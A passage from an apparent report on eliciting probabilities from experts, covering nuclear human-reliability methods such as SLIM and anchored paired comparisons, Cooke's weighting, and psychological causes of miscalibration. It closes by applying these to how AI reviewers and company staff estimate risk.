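Embrey and colleagues developed a different method, the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), in which judges rate the conditions an operator works in. Their example is an operator who must notice that an emergency feedwater pump has failed and step in. The judges decide which conditions matter, then imagine all of them as bad as they could credibly be in a real plant. They give 100 points to the condition whose improvement would help most and score the others in proportion. Each condition's weight is its points divided by the total.

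The judges also rate how good each condition is, from 0 to 100. The index is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's weight multiplied by its rating. The points below are from Embrey and colleagues, and the ratings are hypothetical.

| Condition | Points | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the control panel | 100 | 0.50 | 60 | 30 |
| Training | 50 | 0.25 | 80 | 20 |
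| Time available | 30 | 0.15 | 40 | 6 |
| Written procedures | 20 | 0.10 | 90 | 9 |
| Index | | | | 65 |

An index of 65 isn't a probability. The judges convert it with

$$\log P(\text{success}) = a \times \text{index} + b$$

which again takes at least two tasks with known success rates. Suppose that operators make an error 10% of the time on a task with an index of 20, and 0.1% of the time on a task with an index of 80. With logarithms to base 10, a is about 0.00076 and b about −0.061. The feedwater task then has a success probability of 97.3%, or an error probability of about 1 in 37.

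Comer and colleagues' formula, applied to the same two anchors and the same index, would give 1 in 316. The results differ this much because SLIM uses the logarithm of the probability of success, which is almost proportional to the error probability when errors are rare. The error probability therefore changes almost linearly with the index in SLIM, whereas in Comer and colleagues' formula its logarithm changes linearly. Both methods fit the two anchors exactly, so the anchors can't be used to tell which is right. SLIM can also give impossible values just outside the anchors, since a task with an index of 81 would get a success probability above 100%.

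Embrey and colleagues accept that the case for a logarithmic relationship is mainly empirical. They cite Pontecorvo (1965), who found such a relationship between a similar index and success at maintenance tasks. In their own experiment, they plotted the index against the logarithms of recorded error rates, an approach that fits Comer's formula better than their own. One of these plots gives all the conditions equal weight and leaves out three tasks. A line fitted without those tasks gives weaker support for the method, because analysts would use it on tasks whose error rates are unknown.

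### The 1984 test

Comer and colleagues tested paired comparisons against direct estimates, in which experts write down a probability. They recruited 19 instructors certified to teach the operation of boiling water reactors, a common type of nuclear reactor, with an average of 11 years' experience in power plants. They preferred instructors to working operators because instructors watch many different people deal with simulated accidents.

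The instructors judged 35 possible errors. Fifteen involved whole systems, such as failing to lower the reactor's pressure by hand within ten minutes when normal cooling has failed. The other 20 involved single components, such as picking the wrong switch from a row of similar ones. Each instructor compared every pair within each set, 295 pairs in all, and then estimated each error's probability on a scale that ran down to 1 in 10 million. The comparisons came first so that the instructors couldn't make them match numbers they had already written down.

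The instructors agreed more about the order when they made comparisons than when they gave direct estimates. Judging from Comer and colleagues' agreement scores, two instructors' orderings correlated at about 0.52 to 0.55 on average with comparisons and 0.36 to 0.39 with direct estimates. The instructors also trusted their comparisons more. When asked whether their judgments were accurate, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree), they answered 2.1 on average for comparisons and 3.1 for estimates.

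Even so, the report's abstract calls direct estimation preferable for "ease of application and quality of results". *Evaluation of the use of expert judgment to estimate human error probabilities*, a conference paper on the same test, reaches the same conclusion. The main report's conclusions are more cautious. They describe only minor differences between the methods and base the choice on practical considerations. These favour direct estimation, because an expert can make about 35 estimates in half an hour, while 295 comparisons take about an hour and a half. Comparisons also need at least ten experts instead of six.

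There is little evidence of higher quality. On a log scale, the direct estimates for the 20 component errors had a correlation of 0.68 with the values in a standard handbook of human reliability, and the estimates from comparisons had a correlation of 0.57. (The main report once gives the second correlation as 0.40, but its tables have 0.57.) The two sets of estimates correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.89 for component errors and 0.94 for system errors, as one might expect when the same people made both.

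These correlations cannot show whether the probabilities are at the right level. Comer and colleagues point out that changing the anchors does not affect a correlation, because it only shifts or stretches the logarithmic scale. They had no record of how often operators in real plants made these errors, and they say that nobody had established whether the estimates could predict real error rates.

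The test gives some support to the logarithmic line. Scores from comparisons of component errors correlated at 0.89 with the logarithms of the direct estimates, but at only 0.67 with the estimates themselves. The scores correlated at 0.57 with the logarithms of the handbook's figures and at 0.23 with the figures themselves. This is mild evidence against a line that is nearly straight in plain probabilities, like SLIM's, although SLIM's index is a different kind of score. The first pair of correlations shows only that the logarithmic line suits how these instructors think about probability.

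### Same comparisons, different anchors

Comer and colleagues took their anchors from the instructors' direct estimates, the handbook, and an earlier study of operators' errors in plant simulators. They tried sets of two and four anchors from each source. The table shows the results for four of the component errors.

| Anchors | Ignoring five alarms at once | Picking the wrong valve when the right one is clearly labelled and stands apart | Picking the wrong switch when only labels tell them apart | Missing the last of ten alarms |
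|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two direct estimates | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 25 |
| Four direct estimates | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 17 |
| Two from the handbook | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 4 |
| Four from the handbook | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 25 |
| Two from simulators | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 33 |
| Four from simulators | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 200 |

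Every row uses the same comparisons and ranks the errors in the same order, but the estimated probability of picking the wrong valve ranges from 1 in 140,000 to 1 in 1,000, depending on the anchors. If a safety rule required this probability to be below 1 in 5,000, the estimate would pass with three sets of anchors and fail with the other three. The anchors also change the ratios between errors. In the top row, missing the last alarm is about 20,000 times as likely as ignoring all five alarms, while in the bottom row it is about six times as likely.

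Comer and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the two alarm errors, which they used as the two anchors for both the direct estimates and the handbook. The instructors thought ignoring five alarms was extremely unlikely, which lowered the other estimates. The handbook gave a 25% chance of missing the last of ten alarms, which raised them. The handbook's figure for the wrong valve was about 43 times the one based on direct estimates when they used two anchors, and five times when they used four. Comer and colleagues therefore recommend using more than two anchors.

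Ignoring five alarms was also a poor anchor because instructors judged it inconsistently. Those who ranked it as riskier than their colleagues did when comparing errors tended to rank it as safer than their colleagues did when estimating probabilities. They may have been unsure what the task description meant.

Direct estimates also can't replace an anchor, however many there are, because any error that all the judges share carries over to the whole scale. The same is true of the paintings that Zhao and colleagues had experts score. The close agreement between the instructors' estimates and their anchored comparisons therefore doesn't show that the overall level of the probabilities is right.

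Extrapolation made the estimates very imprecise. With four simulator anchors, the 95% limits for overlooking an out-of-range meter, an error near the middle of the scale, were 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100. For ignoring five alarms, which lay well beyond the safest anchor, they were 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 12. An analyst who reported only the estimate of 1 in 1,250 would hide nearly all of this uncertainty.

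### A small check against simulators

The simulator study comes closest to a check against real behaviour, but it covers only four errors. Readers can calculate the simulator rates from the constants that Comer and colleagues published for their fitted lines.

| Error | Rate in simulators | Instructors' direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the wrong switch, only labels to tell them apart | 0.7% | 0.4% |
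| Turning a rotary control the wrong way | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Picking the wrong switch, switches grouped by function | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| Picking the wrong switch, lines on the panel show the layout | 0.05% | 0.05% |

These figures don't fit well with the idea that people rank risks correctly but misjudge their absolute size. Three of the four estimates are within a factor of about three of the simulator rate, and the four share no large error. The main mistake was about turning a control the wrong way, which operators did in simulators about twelve times as often as the instructors estimated. The ranking from the comparisons has the same error. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, but the rotary control is ranked as safer than the switches grouped by function.

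Four errors are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the simulator rates may be rough too, since 0.06% means only six errors in 10,000 opportunities. But the rotary control does show that anchors can't correct the scale when experts misplace a task on it. Its score put it near the safe end of the scale, while its actual error rate was near the top of the four, so the line through all four anchors was almost flat. This explains the narrow spread in the bottom row of the earlier table. The line through two simulator anchors looked more sensible only because it left out the rotary control. A straight line always fits two anchors perfectly, so two anchors can never show that the experts misplaced a task.

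### Asking how many times riskier

Experts can also state how many times riskier one task is than another. Comer and colleagues described this method, which they call indirect numerical estimation, but did not test it. The ratios set the spacing between tasks, so the analyst needs only one known probability to calculate the rest. But errors in the ratios multiply along a chain of tasks, as they do along a chain of steps to a catastrophe.

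Szwed, van Dorp and colleagues (2006) developed a more elaborate version for the Washington State Ferries, in *A Bayesian paired comparison approach for relative accident probability assessment with covariate information*. Ferry collisions are too rare for records to show how much each hazard adds. Experts therefore compared pairs of situations that differed in features such as visibility or nearby traffic, and judged how much likelier an accident was in one than in the other. The model behind the method is

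$$P(\text{accident in situation } x) = p_0\, e^{\beta \cdot x}$$

where x lists the features of the situation, β is how much each feature matters, and p₀ is the baseline risk. The ratio between two situations depends only on β, because p₀ cancels. The analysis starts with a broad range of possible values for β and narrows it as the experts answer, which gives a range for each ratio instead of a single figure.

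Suppose the experts' answers imply that fog makes a collision five times as likely, with a plausible range from three to eight. If accident records show a risk of 1 in 100,000 crossings in clear weather, the risk in fog is about 1 in 20,000, with a range from 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 12,500. This range, like those in SaferAI's models, leaves out any error that all the experts share.

### Weighting experts by known answers

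Analysts can also use known values to judge the experts instead of fixing the scale. Roger Cooke's method, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Comer and colleagues instead counted all their instructors equally, but dropped any estimate more than two standard deviations from the average on a logarithmic scale. That rule removes an outlying estimate even when it is right.

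For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and should think that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of lying below them. For a calibrated expert, the true answers fall into the four resulting intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Call these proportions p_i, and the proportions actually observed over N questions s_i. The mismatch is

$$2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

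The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large. Analysts approximate this chance with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, an expert whose true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 into the four intervals scores 1. An expert whose estimates run too high might have counts of 6, 12, 2 and 0, which give a mismatch of 22.4 and a score of about 0.00005. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by another score that rewards narrow ranges, so the second expert has almost no influence on the result.

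Cooke's method is a sensible way to find people whose numbers are reliable, and it tests accuracy rather than agreement. But it can discard useful answers from an expert who ranks well. The second expert might have put all 20 quantities in the right order but doubled each one, and then halving the answers would be better than ignoring them. The method is also little help if every expert errs in the same direction, because it can only give the most weight to the one who errs least. And an expert who knows how often valves fail won't necessarily know how often operators panic, so the seed questions need to be close to the real one.

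### Conditions for using anchors on AI risk

These methods could work for AI failures that companies log in large numbers. A company that knows how often its coding agent deletes the wrong file and how often it messages the wrong person could ask experts where an uncounted failure falls between the two. The anchors must be on either side of the risk being estimated, or at least close to it, and each needs enough recorded events. If a failure happened 4 times in 4,000 uses, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 390. An anchor that rough may be good enough for interpolation, but extrapolating from it is dangerous.

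The company also needs a reason to trust the curve between the anchors. It can test the curve by leaving out each known failure in turn and predicting its rate from the others. The nuclear data would have failed this test. A line through the other three simulator anchors predicts an error rate of about 1 in 1,600 for the rotary control, but the simulator rate was about 1 in 170.

Catastrophes meet neither condition. Suppose the anchors are AI failures with estimated rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and the comparisons place a catastrophe at 1 in 10 million. If the first anchor is twice the true rate and the second is half the true rate, the estimate for the catastrophe is too low by a factor of 32. Nobody could test the curve at that end, because there are no recorded AI catastrophes to leave out and predict. Comer and colleagues' advice to compare only similar tasks also applies here, because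 a catastrophe may have quite different causes from a deleted file.

The nuclear analysts asked their instructors to judge single errors, such as using the wrong switch, not to compare one with a meltdown. The instructors thought most of these errors happened between once in ten and once in 10,000 attempts. The analysts used the risk assessment to estimate the probability of an accident. AI risk analysts could do the same with the steps in a model like SaferAI's, using anchored comparisons where similar steps have known rates.

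## What explains the gap across the cases

Psychologists have several explanations for why people rank items sensibly but assign them inaccurate numbers. These explanations predict different errors, so the cases in this report can help distinguish between them.

| Judges | What they ranked, directly or through their numbers | Number they had to give | Is there a true value? | Feedback | Remedies tried |
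|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Patients by risk | Probability of death or disease | Yes | They often learn the outcome but rarely see their estimates scored | Recalibration, combining estimates with formulas |
| Jurors | Companies' conduct | Punitive damages in dollars | No agreed one | None | Rating scales, reference cases, typical past awards |
| People rating AI outputs | Chatbot answers | Score for quality or harm | For harm, only in principle | Almost none | Comparisons, a further rater for disputes |
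| Reward models | Answers to one prompt | A score | Only if the score stands for something measurable | People's choices | Safety labels, an option to reject every answer |
| Anthropic's staff | Nothing | Chance that a model could replace a researcher | Yes, but hard to establish | Slow and indirect | Follow-up questions, outside review |
| Forecasters of catastrophe | Dangers by likelihood | Probability of extinction | Disputed for a single event | None in time | Known risks as examples, splitting the question |
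| Exam judges | Questions by difficulty | Share of borderline candidates who would answer correctly | Yes, but not for the pass mark | Only if the board shows them results | Discussion, real results, equating |
| Nuclear instructors | Operators' errors | Probability of each error | Yes, but hardly anyone had counted | They watched errors without counting them | Anchors |

Doctors misjudge the risk of death even though death is a definite event and they often learn when a patient has died. So neither the lack of a true value nor a complete lack of feedback can explain the gap in every case.

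### No shared unit

Kahneman and his colleagues argued that jurors agree about blame but each convert it into dollars at their own rate. If that is the only source of error, one person's numbers should all be off by the same factor. Anything that changes that person's rate should change all the numbers by the same proportion, so their ratios stay the same.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested something close to this with prices. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. A random draw determined whether a student actually bought something, so the decisions were real. The table groups the students by their two digits.

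| Last two digits | Average wine | Rare wine | Rare ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $11.73 | 1.36 |
| Second fifth | $14.45 | $22.45 | 1.55 |
| Middle fifth | $12.55 | $18.09 | 1.44 |
| Fourth fifth | $15.45 | $24.55 | 1.59 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 | 1.35 |

Students with the highest digits offered more than three times as much as those with the lowest, but the ratio between their offers for the two wines hardly changed. More than 95% of the students valued the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the amounts are arbitrary but consistent relative to one another.

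Another of their experiments separates ranking from numerical judgment more directly. Ninety students first considered an amount taken from their social security number, then named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. The students also ranked the noise among ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The social security number had no detectable effect on where they ranked it.

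The arbitrary level persisted through nine rounds of pricing the same noises, and it persisted when the stakes were ten times as high. In an auction, bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from 10 cents did not converge with groups that had started from $1. The 10-cent groups earned an average of 8 cents per noise, and the $1 groups earned 59 cents. Overseers who see one another's estimates could similarly come to agree on a number that only reflects where the discussion started.

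The strength of this effect is uncertain, because later experiments have found anything from a large effect to none. Researchers also sometimes disagree about what counts as a failed replication. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they could not replicate the original result, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), of the blog Data Colada, replied that the new data were entirely consistent with it.

Private units explain jurors' judgments well but doctors' judgments badly. Probability has a standard unit, with fixed meanings for 0% and 100%. If people chose their units arbitrarily, about as many should err low as high, but the practitioners' median estimates in the American and Turkish surveys were all too high. Very small probabilities may be an exception. Most people have no feeling for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, so they may choose units there almost as arbitrarily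 as they do with dollars. This would fit the public's estimates of extinction risk, which differed greatly between two question formats.

### Judging each item against the last one

Research on perception suggests that a person's private unit is often unstable, because people judge each item partly by comparing it with the one before.

The evidence comes from a task called absolute identification. A person hears one tone at a time from a set of tones that differ in only one respect, such as loudness, and has to give its number in the set. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people are surprisingly bad at this, even when they can easily tell any two of the tones apart. Researchers measure performance in bits, where b bits is equivalent to identifying 2ᵇ items without error. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists limits of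 about 2.2 bits for loudness and 2.3 for pitch, or roughly five tones. The limit for the strength of a smell is 1.5 bits, or about three levels. The highest limit listed is 4.5 bits for the angle of a line, or about 23 angles.

Poor hearing doesn't explain the limit. Spreading a set of tones from a range of 420–563 Hz to one of 363–652 Hz made them easier to tell apart but barely improved identification. Stewart and colleagues argue that people have no lasting memory of absolute loudness to consult. They propose that a person works out an answer roughly as

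$$\text{answer} = \text{correct answer to the last item} + \text{judged difference from the last item}$$

with some noise in turning the result into a category. This would explain why answers lean toward the previous item, which happens in every experiment of this kind that they know of. They also describe an experiment with only two categories, high tones and low tones. Anyone who could remember a single boundary would find it trivial, but people were accurate only when comparing a tone with the previous one was enough to settle the answer. That is discouraging for a reviewer who has to hold a fixed cut-off for "too dangerous" in mind through a long day.

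If people judge items relative to one another rather than against a stable private unit, changing the order of the items should change the numbers they give. Ariely and colleagues varied the order in which students priced noises. Students asked for $5.56 to hear a five-minute noise if they had just priced a shorter one, but only $3.65 if they had just priced a longer one, so their unit had shifted within three questions.

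In the laboratory, the experimenter usually gives the correct answer after each tone, which stops errors from building up. People who score AI outputs rarely get this feedback. If a reviewer scored each output only by comparing it with the last one, and each comparison was typically off by half a point, the scores would typically be off by two points after 16 outputs. The ends of the scale and the reviewer's memory of other outputs would limit the drift, but some of it could remain.

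The order effects are well established, but the explanation isn't. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two experiments as evidence against it. Other critics found that people identify an item more accurately when it differs greatly from the previous one. The model did not seem to predict this without getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict it when fitted to the raw data, though he accepts that the model underestimates the effect.

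Relative judgement fits the translators, who marked the same error far more consistently when they read two translations together. It fits the exam judges poorly, since their direct estimates tracked real difficulty better than their rankings did on five of six tests. It also predicts inconsistent estimates, but doesn't explain why nearly all of them were too high. The results for tones don't show that doctors can tell apart only five levels of risk, because tones differ in one respect and patients differ in dozens.

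### Missing base rates and feedback

People may err in a consistent direction because they judge the case in front of them and neglect how common the outcome is. Suppose the evidence about a new product favours success by three to one. If half of such products succeed, the chance of success is 75%. If only one in ten does, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the evidence raises them to 1 to 3, and the chance is 25%. Someone who ignores the base rate answers 75% both times. Among products with the same 10% base rate, this mistake multiplies each product's odds of success by nine, so their ranking stays the same.

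Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, found such a pattern at a Canadian centre that advises inventors. Its full-time analysts rated each idea on 37 points and then formed an overall judgement. Among the 559 ideas whose fate the researchers could trace, the analysts ranked accurately, but their judgements implied probabilities that were too high and too extreme. The analysts had training, a structured procedure and a large library of past reviews, and inventors paid for their advice.

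Åstebro and Koehler's account also predicts that people will overestimate rare outcomes and underestimate common ones. Their estimates will vary too much from case to case when the evidence is weak, because they don't allow for its weakness, and too little when it is strong.

The medical cases mostly fit the pattern of overestimating rare outcomes and underestimating common ones. The doctors in PERCEIVE overestimated deaths within a year by a factor of 1.2 and the rarer deaths within 30 days by a factor of 1.9. Intensive-care staff underestimated survival, the common outcome. The pattern could also explain why doctors overestimate how long terminally ill patients will live, since early death is common among those patients. The PERCEIVE doctors ranked patients less well for second operations than for deaths, and they also spread their estimates for operations further beyond what the evidence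 justified. The well-calibrated oncologists had been asked about groups of similar patients, which draws attention to the base rate.

But the family physicians in Istanbul gave COVID-19 a median probability of 80% before any test when the evidence supported about 50%. Neglecting a base rate near one half shouldn't push estimates up. Base-rate neglect also explains little about jurors' dollar awards, which have no base rate, or about estimates of the risk of human extinction, where nobody knows the base rate.

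If judges lack information about outcomes, giving it to them should help. Experiments on training support this, but the effect depends on the kind of feedback. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) distinguish performance feedback from environmental feedback. Performance feedback shows people how good their probabilities have been, for example that they were right only 70% of the time when they said 90%. Environmental feedback teaches them about the subject. In an experiment on art history, performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination, while environmental feedback improved discrimination but increased overconfidence.

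Earlier experiments that Stone and Opel review had similar results. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, and discussed each person's calibration with them after every session. Calibration improved, mostly after the first session, but discrimination did not. Benson and Önkal (1992) had people forecast football games. Feedback on calibration made the forecasters better calibrated, but feedback on discrimination did not improve either skill.

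These experiments are some of the best evidence that ranking cases and assigning probabilities to them are separate skills. They also suggest that when companies teach reviewers how AI systems fail, the training may help them spot the more dangerous output but make them too sure of their probabilities, unless someone also scores those probabilities against outcomes.

### Random error in the answers

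Some miscalibration may come from random error rather than bias. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same answers could look overconfident or underconfident depending on how the researcher sorted them. They explain this with a model in which people's true judgements are sound but their stated answers contain random error.

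Suppose a form has five boxes, for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and events of each probability are equally common. A judge knows the right box but marks the one above it a fifth of the time and the one below it another fifth. If there is no box above or below, the judge marks the right one. Events with a true chance of 90% are then marked 90% four times in five and 70% otherwise. Their average answer is 86%, so the judge looks too cautious. But of the events marked 90%, four-fifths have a true chance of 90% and one-fifth have a true chance of 70%, so only 86% of them happen and the judge looks overconfident.

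Schulman and colleagues started from the true risk and found physicians' estimates too moderate, while Gwilym and colleagues started from the stated risk and found them too extreme. The different starting points may explain the opposite findings, because the same doctors, making noisy estimates, could produce both results.

Exam judges' estimates look too close together when researchers sort the questions by real difficulty, but this may be regression to the mean. If the estimates are as spread out as the real figures and the two correlate at 0.6, questions 20 points easier than average will get estimates that are, on average, only 12 points above the mean, and questions with estimates 20 points above the mean will turn out to be only 12 points easier on average. Stretching the estimates, as Humphry and others suggest, would then make predictions for individual questions worse.

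Researchers dispute how much of the known overconfidence is only noise. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed studies in which people choose between two answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and state their confidence. They found very little support for a real bias in such data, and an error model closely matched almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. Budescu and colleagues (1997), however, developed a method for separating bias from noise and, in a new experiment, found clear overconfidence beyond the amount expected from noise. Harvey (1997) objects that the people who blame noise seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

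Noise can also raise the average estimate of a rare event. If a judge's odds are three times too high half the time and three times too low the other half, their average is about 1.7 times the true odds.

| True risk | Average stated risk | Stated ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 32.7% | 1.17 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 1.43 |
| 1% | 1.64% | 1.64 |

Noise of this size could account for the overestimate of deaths within a year in PERCEIVE. But it can't raise the average by more than a factor of 1.67, so it can't explain the 1.9-fold overestimate of deaths within 30 days. Larger errors would raise the average more, but symmetrical errors in the odds don't move the median, so they can't explain why the American practitioners' median estimate for breast cancer was about 20 times too high.

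### Unequal costs of error

People may also give a number that differs from what they believe because one kind of mistake would cost them more. Suppose that a surgeon thinks a patient's risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 15%. If being a point too low is as bad as being a point too high, the best answer is 10%. In general, if each point too low costs u and each point too high costs o, the best answer leaves a share

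$$\frac{u}{u+o}$$

of the surgeon's belief below it. If an unexpected death brings four times as much trouble as an unnecessary warning, that share is 80% and the surgeon should answer 13%.

This explanation predicts that the error will reverse direction if the opposite error becomes the less harmful way to be wrong, and that it will disappear when the judge is certain of the number. It fits surgeons who exaggerate risk as a precaution, but not the practitioners who got the arithmetic problem wrong.

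Rewarding accuracy doesn't reliably fix the problem either. The inventors' advisers had a commercial reason to be right, and Ariely and colleagues' students faced real payments. Money may make people try harder, but if they don't know what a number should mean, trying harder won't help them find out.

Staff at AI companies are probably under pressure to give low risk estimates, because a high one can delay a product. A company could test whether wording like that in Anthropic's survey adds to this pressure by giving half of its staff a neutral version and comparing the answers.

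### Which remedy suits which cause

No single cause explains every case in the table, and several probably affect the same people. A doctor can neglect the base rate, add a safety margin and then tick the wrong box. The remedies therefore correct only part of the error, and conditions in AI oversight make each of them less effective.

| Cause | Remedy | Main obstacle in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
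| No shared unit | A shared reference case | New systems fail in ways that no reference case resembles |
| Comparison with the last item | Reference cases that stay in view, varied order | The reference cases go out of date |
| Unknown base rate | Anchors, or scored feedback on outcomes | Serious harms are rare and outcomes often go unrecorded |
| Random error | Averaging over judges | Judges share sources, so their errors aren't independent |
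| Unequal costs of error | A neutral question, judges with no stake | Few outsiders have enough access to judge |

A shared reference case makes judges agree with each other, but only an anchor, a case whose value is set from outside, makes the level they agree on correct. The order in which judges see the cases also matters. In one of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, students considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to three different noises, in either rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three amounts. Students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63, even though they had just seen the lowest amount. If a company opens its training with an extreme example, more typical ones later may not undo the effect.

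Scored feedback works when harms are frequent enough. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 outputs a week and gives each a 1% chance of causing harm. If the company learns what happened and none of the first 300 outputs, or six weeks' worth, causes harm, the estimate is probably too high, because a true risk of 1% would produce such a run only 5% of the time. For an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the same check takes 30,000 outputs, or more than 11 years. A company could pool the outcomes from 100 reviewers and reach 30,000 in about six weeks, but this would check the group's average estimate rather than any one person's. The company would also need users to report the harm, and it would have to start again if a new model failed at a different rate.

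Averaging has a limit that more judges can't overcome. If b is the error that all the judges share and s is the typical size of each judge's own error, the average of n judges is typically off by

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

If the error that judges share and each judge's own random error are both a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, one judge is typically off by a factor of about 26, and the average of 100 judges by a factor of about 10. Adding AI judges may help even less than adding people, since models trained on similar text may share more of their mistakes. Averaging still reduces random error, and a company can do it without knowing any outcomes.

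A neutral question can remove a hint about the expected answer, but for very small risks, neither percentages nor "1 in X" is obviously the neutral format.

An overseer can check for most of these causes before any harm occurs. If reviewers' scores change when the outputs come in a different order, they are judging each output against the previous one. If a reviewer gives the same output different scores a month apart, the scores contain random error that averaging can reduce. If multiplying each reviewer's numbers by a constant chosen for that reviewer removes most of the disagreement, the reviewers lack a shared unit. If staff who would lose money from a delay give lower risk estimates than equally informed outsiders, incentives may be responsible. These checks would not reveal a neglected base rate, because reviewers who all overestimate a rare harm by the same factor would pass them all.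 Detecting that mistake requires a record of how often the harm happens.
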